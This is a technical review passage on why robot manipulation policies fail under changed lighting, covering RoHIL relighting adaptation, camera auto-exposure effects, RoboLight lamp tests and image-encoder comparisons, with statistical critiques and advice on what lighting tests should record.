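Masking the background can fix some brightness problems. In the earlier example of an agent that averages the positions of bright pixels, turning a grey background black would restore the correct answer. But if the target itself gets darker, even a perfect mask leaves its new grey level unchanged. Masking can also hide a black target on a white background, because multiplying the background by 0 makes it black too.

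### Does a small change in features guarantee a small loss?

Lyu and colleagues derived a limit on the generalisation gap that supports the general idea behind these methods. Let φ(s) be a network's features for an image *s*, and f(s) the same image with a changed appearance. Suppose the features never move by more than ϱ:

‖φ(f(s)) − φ(s)‖ ≤ ϱ for every *s*

If the physics and starting states stay the same, the limit for a fixed policy is

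gap ≤ L_r L_π ϱ (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ)

L_π is the most the action can change per unit change in the features, L_r is the most the reward can change per unit change in the action, and T + 1 is the number of steps. The theorem also assumes that small changes in state or action never change the next state abruptly. The platform game violates this assumption because jumping or not jumping at an obstacle leads to very different results.

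The proof also ignores how a wrong action affects later states, because it compares rewards along the same sequence of states. Including that effect adds a term that is still proportional to ϱ but can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Identical features would still guarantee no loss, but a small difference in features could lead to a large loss in a long task.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the gap can be small only if the features stay close together, but this doesn't follow from an upper limit, because features may move far in directions that the policy ignores. A small ϱ can also be misleading. Dividing all features by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the policy unchanged, but makes ϱ a tenth as large and L_π ten times as large.

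In practice, feature distance and robustness seem to be related. Lyu and colleagues tested six reinforcement-learning methods under new colours and video backgrounds. For methods known to generalise well, such as SVEA, both features and actions usually changed less than they did for DrQ, which generalises poorly.

Yang and colleagues' imitation policies allow a more direct comparison under changed lighting, because their keypoints all use the same image coordinates.

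| Method | Average keypoint movement | Success lost under new lighting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CARROT | 0.090 | 17.9 |
| Zero-DCE | 0.107 | 1.5 |
| RetinexNet | 0.120 | 13.0 |
| Stem-OB | 0.165 | 39.2 |
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 0.215 | 46.4 |

The two methods with the most keypoint movement also had the largest drops in success rate, but the two rankings differ for the other three methods. Zero-DCE's success rate barely fell, from 58.4% under normal lighting to 56.9% under the new lighting, because it was already low. CARROT's fell more but was still higher under the new lighting, at 70.2%.

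## Do policies on real robots fail when the light changes?

They can fail badly. On one robot arm, four policies trained by reinforcement learning were nearly perfect under their training light, but succeeded in only 13% to 50% of trials after the lamps and daylight changed. In another experiment, four imitation-learning policies did about as well as before when the room light fell to less than a tenth of its original level. Their cameras apparently compensated for the darkness, so the policies received images hardly darker than usual.

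### Reinforcement learning on a real arm

*RoHIL* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2026) starts from HIL-SERL, a training method in which an operator first demonstrates the task 20 or 30 times. The robot then practises, and the operator takes over with a hand controller when it goes wrong. SAC trains the policy on the demonstrations, corrections and practice. The policy receives the arm's position signals and images from a camera on the robot's wrist, and outputs small movements of the gripper.

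The four tasks were pushing a memory module into a motherboard, plugging in a USB connector, switching on a circuit breaker and wiping a table. Each policy trained at one workstation for 30,000 to 95,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues then changed the spotlights and window light in stages from 0% to 100%, and compared methods at the 60% stage. Their method for adapting an existing policy to new light is also called RoHIL.

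| Task | Original policy, new light | Adapted policy, new light | Best other method, new light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory module | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| USB connector | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Table wiping | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Circuit breaker | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Zhang and colleagues report running 60 trials for each success rate, but most of the rates in their full comparison may come from 30. Of those 24 rates, 23 are whole multiples of 1/30, which would be extremely unlikely with 60 trials each. Even with 30 trials, chance could not explain the difference between the original and adapted policies on any of the tasks.

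The paper describes the original policies as near-perfect under the old lighting. For the adapted policies, it tabulates success under the old lighting only for the USB task, where the robot succeeded in all 30 trials.

The failures look like errors in locating objects. Captions on the project page for *RoHIL* describe a misaligned memory module, a gripper that misses the breaker's latch, and bright highlights that disrupt wiping. On the USB task, the main problem was glare on the gripper's jaws.

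The other methods in the comparison had no special protection against lighting changes. One of them, IBRL, combines reinforcement learning with an imitation policy. It still succeeded in 87% of USB trials, but in only 37% to 43% of trials on the other tasks. A policy trained with rewards therefore doesn't always fail when the lighting changes. The three imitation-learning methods scored between 7% and 40%. It is hard to know how much the lighting lowered their scores, because imitation policies often fail at such precise insertions even when nothing changes.

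### How the adaptation works

The adaptation uses only recordings from the original workstation. It takes 15,000 training steps and no further robot trials.

1. **Relighting.** A generative video model redraws the recorded images under four new lighting conditions. Each condition comes from a panoramic picture that stores how much light arrives from every direction. With the original, every recording now exists in five versions, which share the same actions, rewards and end-of-episode labels.
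2. **Mixing.** Half of each training batch comes from a pool in which a share α is the robot's practice under the old light, and the rest is relit practice and relit demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues call α the retention coefficient and set it to 0.75. The other half of the batch contains demonstrations in both old and new light.
3. **Anchoring.** Two penalties keep the network close to a frozen copy of the original policy.

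Relighting, like other augmentation, leaves the recorded actions and rewards valid because light doesn't affect the physics. Unlike colour jitter, it can also move a shadow or put a highlight on a metal jaw.

A retention coefficient of 0.75 doesn't mean that three quarters of all training images have the old light. If the program draws evenly from the five versions of each demonstration, a fifth of the demonstration half is original. The overall share is then

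0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.475

or slightly less than half.

The two penalties are

L_features = 0.2 ρ ‖φ(o) − φ_old(o)‖²

L_actions = 0.1 ρ ‖μ(s) − μ_old(s)‖²

In these penalties, φ is the set of features that the network computes from an image, μ is the centre of the range of actions it would choose, and the subscript "old" marks the frozen copy. The factor ρ falls steadily from 1 to 0.33 during training, which lets the network change more later on. Both penalties apply only to demonstrations, because the robot's practice includes failures and anchoring to those would teach the new policy to repeat them.

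These formulas are odd because, for the relit images in the demonstrations, the penalties pull the network towards the original policy's response to the relit image, which is the response that needs to change. It might be better to pull it towards the original policy's response to the same scene in the old light. The falling value of ρ and the fairly small weights may explain why the penalties don't block the adaptation.

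Relighting is slow. The chosen video model, DiffusionRenderer, took 6.8 hours to process 8,000 recorded steps from one camera. A competing model gave slightly smoother video but took 48.6 hours.

### Why plain fine-tuning forgets the old light

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network on new data. The same weights process images in both kinds of light, so an update that improves the response to relit images also changes the response to the original ones. If the training batches contain few original images, the loss does little to counteract this change.

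Reinforcement learning adds a further problem if old-light failures disappear from the training data. Suppose the Q-network has learned from failed practice that pushing a misaligned connector has a value of 0.1 and that realigning it first has a value of 0.8. Without those failures in the data, updates on other images might raise the value of pushing to 0.9, and the actor would then learn to push. During ordinary practice the robot would try this and fail, which would lower the value again, but the adaptation uses no new trials.

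Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of their method on the USB task, with 30 trials for each success rate.

| Training | Old light | New light |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0, no penalties | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| α = 0, both penalties | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| α = 0.75, no penalties | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| α = 0.75, feature penalty | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| α = 0.75, action penalty | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| α = 0.75, both penalties | 1.00 | 1.00 |

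In the first version, plain fine-tuning, the only old-light images come from demonstrations, so the Q-network receives no examples of failure under the old light. Success under the old light fell from nearly perfect to 10 of 30 trials, while success under the new light was 57%, hardly better than the original policy's 50%.

A policy trained mostly on relit images still did poorly on them, which forgetting alone doesn't explain. Value errors that the robot can't correct by trial are a likely cause, since they would affect both kinds of light. With α = 0.75 but no penalties, longer training didn't solve the problem. Success fluctuated, and after 30,000 steps it was well below the original policy's level under the old light.

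The feature penalty mainly helped under the new light, where successes rose from 20 to 29 out of 30. Under the old light, successes fell from 23 to 17, but this could be chance. The action penalty restored performance under the old light, and only the two penalties together reached 30 out of 30 under both lights. Even with a perfect score in 30 trials, the true success rate could still be about 89%.

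### What remains uncertain about the robot-arm results

Zhang and colleagues used the USB task to choose both α, from 21 values, and the number of training steps, so the perfect scores on that task may slightly overstate the method's performance. They used the same settings on the other three tasks without a new search, so the improvements there are better evidence that the method works in general.

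The project page also lists 100 successes in a row for the memory and USB tasks, 25 for the breaker and 10 for wiping. If the breaker policy succeeds in 83% of trials, the chance of 25 successes in a row is about 1%. Those runs probably took place under easier lighting or were part of a longer series.

The paper gives lighting shift as percentages with no physical unit and reports no light readings, exposure settings or pixel statistics. Five of the ten test conditions are panoramic light maps of the kind used for relighting, and the paper refers to the same set of conditions for its training images, so some of the test light may have resembled the relit training images. It is also unclear how a physical robot worked under a light map. The video model takes about three seconds per image, and a successful USB trial lasted less than four seconds, so the model can't have redrawn the camera's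 view live.

The whole adaptation worked much better than no adaptation, but the results don't show that it needs a large video model, because none of the five competing methods used colour jitter or another colour change on the same recordings.

### How a camera can hide a darker room

In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) tested four imitation-learning policies on a low-cost robot arm. The task was to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. ACT and Diffusion Policy had no earlier robot training, while SmolVLA and π0.5 started from large pretrained models. All four learned from the same 50 demonstrations, recorded at about 500 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface).

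Each policy made ten attempts in normal light (an average of 519 lux) and ten in low light (45 lux), with the ball in the same ten places. ACT succeeded 5 times in normal light and 4 times in low light, SmolVLA twice and once, Diffusion Policy 6 and 7 times, and π0.5 succeeded 7 times in both. Together, the policies succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light.

The recorded video explains why so little changed. On a scale from 0 to 255, the average brightness of the front camera's image fell 3%, from 161.3 to 155.9, and that of the wrist camera's image fell 19%. Both cameras were set to automatic exposure when Cowling read their settings after the experiment.

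A camera with automatic exposure measures the brightness of its recent images and adjusts itself to stay near a target. It can collect light for longer in each frame, or amplify the sensor's signal, which is known as raising the gain. Before clipping, a stored pixel value is roughly proportional to

(E × t × g)^(1/2.2)

where E is the light reaching that part of the sensor, t the exposure time and g the gain. If the light falls by a factor of 11.5 and the exposure time rises from 2 to 23 milliseconds, the stored value doesn't change.

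At 30 frames per second, each frame lasts 33 milliseconds, so a camera that already needed a 5-millisecond exposure in normal light couldn't fully compensate for dim light by exposing for longer. It would have to raise the gain, which also amplifies noise, or record fewer frames per second. Longer exposure can also blur a moving arm. Cowling found only slightly more repeated frames in low light and no sign of extra blur, but video compression had removed most of the evidence about noise.

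At the front camera, the light had fallen by a factor of 10.7. With exposure and gain locked, every stored pixel value would have been multiplied by about

10.7^(−1/2.2) ≈ 0.34

and the average would have dropped from 161 to about 55. No policy received such images, so the experiment doesn't show that any of them tolerates the dark. Cowling makes the same point, and also notes that without a locked-exposure test the role of automatic exposure is an inference, though a strong one.

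The small number of trials also makes the result uncertain. The estimated change in success was −2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −23 to +19. Cowling estimates a 2.4% probability that success dropped by at least 20 points and a 19% probability that it dropped by at least 10. The two lighting conditions were also tested on consecutive days, and one person, who knew the lighting condition, placed the ball and judged every attempt.

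An accidental repeat of the low-light test shows how noisy results from ten attempts can be. Diffusion Policy succeeded seven times in each of two runs, ten minutes apart, but the outcomes matched at only 6 of the 10 ball positions, about as many as chance would produce.

Automatic exposure may help explain why lighting often seems more harmful in simulation than on real robots. A simulated brightness filter changes the picture after rendering, when no camera can correct it. A real robot's camera corrects for brightness before the image is stored, so a moderate change in room light may not change what the policy receives.

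### Why automatic exposure can't fix shadows and glare

The camera applies the same, or nearly the same, exposure time to the whole picture, so it can't restore the relative brightness of a lit surface and a shaded one. Suppose that in training two identical surfaces each send 0.4 units of light to the camera, and a new shadow later reduces the second to 0.2. If the camera raises the exposure to restore the average, the values become about 0.53 and 0.27. The first surface is still twice as bright as the second, and it is now brighter than it was in training.

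A patch of glare has the opposite effect. It raises the measured average brightness, so the camera may shorten the exposure and darken the rest of the image. This could matter for a wrist camera with shiny gripper jaws in view, as on the USB task.

The robot-arm experiments changed the position of the lamps and the daylight as well as the amount of light, so they don't contradict Cowling's result. Automatic exposure would have removed only part of the change, and it is unknown whether the wrist camera used this feature. The camera was a RealSense model, and Intel's *Realsense node*, a guide to software for such cameras, describes a setting that turns automatic exposure off.

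### Intensity, direction and colour tested separately

In *RoboLight*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an enclosure with light-blocking curtains and eight programmable lamps around a robot arm. They recorded 2,800 episodes of three tasks under 14 kinds of light. A person demonstrated each movement once, and the robot replayed it under every lighting condition, so that only the light changed.

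They then trained Diffusion Policy, an imitation-learning method, and tested it under three lighting changes: halving the blue part of the lamps' colour, the brightness of the lamps on the right, or the brightness of all the lamps. They ran 20 trials of each task under each change, for a total of 180 across all tasks. The table gives the results for stacking a red, a green and a blue cube, in that order.

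| Test light | Red cube placed | Green cube placed | Whole stack | Position error, red cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 11.8 mm |
| Blue halved | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 15.6 mm |
| Right side halved | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 26.9 mm |
| All lamps halved | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 24.6 mm |

The position error, which is the distance between the cube and the place where the gripper closed, more than doubled when the light was dimmed or the balance of light from different directions changed. In most failures, the robot went through the right steps but closed its gripper in the wrong place, missed the cube, and carried on stacking with nothing in its hand.

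When all lamps were dimmed by half, success fell by 30 percentage points for the first cube and by 50 for the whole stack. Because one missed cube ruins the rest, the result for the whole stack makes each grasp look worse than it was.

Jin and colleagues conclude that a change of colour lowered success most consistently across the three tasks. On the stacking task, however, it lowered success the least, from 14 to 8 successes in 20, and that drop could be due to chance. The other drops on that task, to 4 and 2 successes, are much harder to attribute to chance.

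The stacking policy had also trained under purple light of only 95 lux, so these numbers may not apply to an ordinary room. The three changes overlap, since halving the blue light or the lamps on one side also reduces the total light.

Halving 95 lux gives about 48, close to the 45 lux at which Cowling's policies worked as well as before. However, Jin and colleagues calibrated exposure and white balance before each session and apparently didn't let the camera adjust itself, so the policy would have received darker images when the light was dimmed. The comparison is consistent with the camera explanation but doesn't prove it, because the robots, tasks and training light also differed.

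Jin and colleagues also relit recordings from their enclosure by blending pairs of them in raw form, which produced 196,000 further episodes under intermediate light. This works because light from separate lamps adds up. If one lamp alone gives a surface a linear value of 0.2 and another gives it 0.3, both together give 0.5. Raw sensor values add in this way, but the values in ordinary image files don't, because they are stored on a nonlinear scale.

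Policies trained on blended images succeeded in 65%, 80% and 25% of trials on the three tasks, compared with 70%, 95% and 35% for policies trained on real images in the same light. With 20 trials each, the differences are small. Blending follows the physics more closely than a generative video model does, but it needs matching recordings under each lamp, which aren't available for a robot in an ordinary workshop.

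### The same robot with different visual features

Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, tested how much a policy's robustness depends on its image encoder, the part of the network that processes images. They trained imitation-learning policies for a two-armed robot with human-like hands, using 200 demonstrations per task. The policies differed only in their encoders, which were pretrained and whose weights stayed fixed.

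The tests covered three tasks, with 12 trials per task under each lighting condition. In one condition, an extra bulb above and in front of the robot cast shadows over the table. In the other, the usual lights were dimmer. The scores are average percentages and include partial credit, such as a quarter point for picking up a soap dispenser without dispensing any soap.

| Image encoder | Original light | Extra bulb | Dimmed |
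|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | 81 | 51 | 43 |
| MVP | 52 | 6 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 | 36 | 22 | 24 |

CAIP, the paper's own encoder, learned from about 32,000 hours of first-person video to match images with the hand movements that followed. MVP learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and the Qwen3.5 encoder comes from a model that handles images and text.

On the soap task, the policy with CAIP scored 100 under the original light and 94 with the extra bulb, while the policy with MVP dropped from 94 to 8. The two policies used the same demonstrations and differed only in their visual features. Those features probably explain the gap, since one this large in 12 trials is unlikely to be due to chance. Success under the training light is therefore a poor predictor of how well a policy will handle shadows.

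The MVP policies did worst with the added bulb, while the CAIP policies did worst with the dimmed lights. Sharma and colleagues give no light readings for either change, so readers can't tell which was larger.

A policy can get better at handling new lighting without seeing it in training. *RoboAug* (2026) describes robot policies trained with altered backgrounds and an objective that compares regions of the image. In tests on two kinds of robot, covering ten tasks and 20 unfamiliar kinds of light, the method was more stable than its best competitor. On a task of opening a pot and handling corn, it succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 30% for the competitor. That task is the paper's chosen example, so the average advantage may be smaller.

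*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 10,000 real trials of policies trained only in simulation. Policies trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning coped better with changed objects and surroundings than those trained by imitation alone. This finding isn't specific to lighting, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning makes a policy more fragile than imitation does. The study also found that varying the table height and camera position during training helped more than varying lights or textures.

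### What should a lighting test record?

Camera images can differ from the training images even when the light level is the same. In Cowling's experiment, the normal light had the same lux level as the demonstrations, but the front camera's images were 47% more saturated in colour. The low-light images were closer to the training images in both saturation and white balance, despite the different lux level.

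A useful report needs measurements from each stage between the lamp and the policy.

| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Room | Lux at the work surface and at each camera, and the type, colour and position of the lights |
| Camera | Exposure mode and time, gain, white balance, backlight compensation, flicker filter and frame rate |
| Image | Average brightness, contrast, colour balance and share of clipped pixels, next to the same values for the training images |

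The image statistics should come from the pictures the policy receives, after any cropping or normalisation. It also helps to measure the target and its surroundings separately, because an average over the whole picture can stay the same when a shadow falls on the target. Cowling suggests using the first frame of each attempt, before the robot's movements affect the average.

Camera settings can reset without warning when someone reconnects the camera, so the program should save them with every trial. Cowling also advises against correcting even an obvious mistake in the settings between recording the demonstrations and testing the policy, since the correction would change the images.

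Testers should leave the camera as it will be in use if they want to know whether a robot will work in a dim room. To find out whether the policy itself tolerates dark images, they should lock exposure, gain and white balance at their training values. Running both tests would show how much of the robustness comes from the camera. Shortening the locked exposure while the room stays the same would darken the images without moving any shadows, which is the closest real equivalent of a simulated brightness filter.

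Every comparison should include equal numbers of trials under the old and new light. Without the trials under the old light, researchers can't tell how much a policy has forgotten after adapting to the new one. Alternating the two conditions within a day would keep changes in daylight or in the robot from affecting only one condition.

Ten trials per condition are too few for most purposes. Cowling calculated that they give a 12% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 70% to 40%, while 40 trials give a 72% chance.
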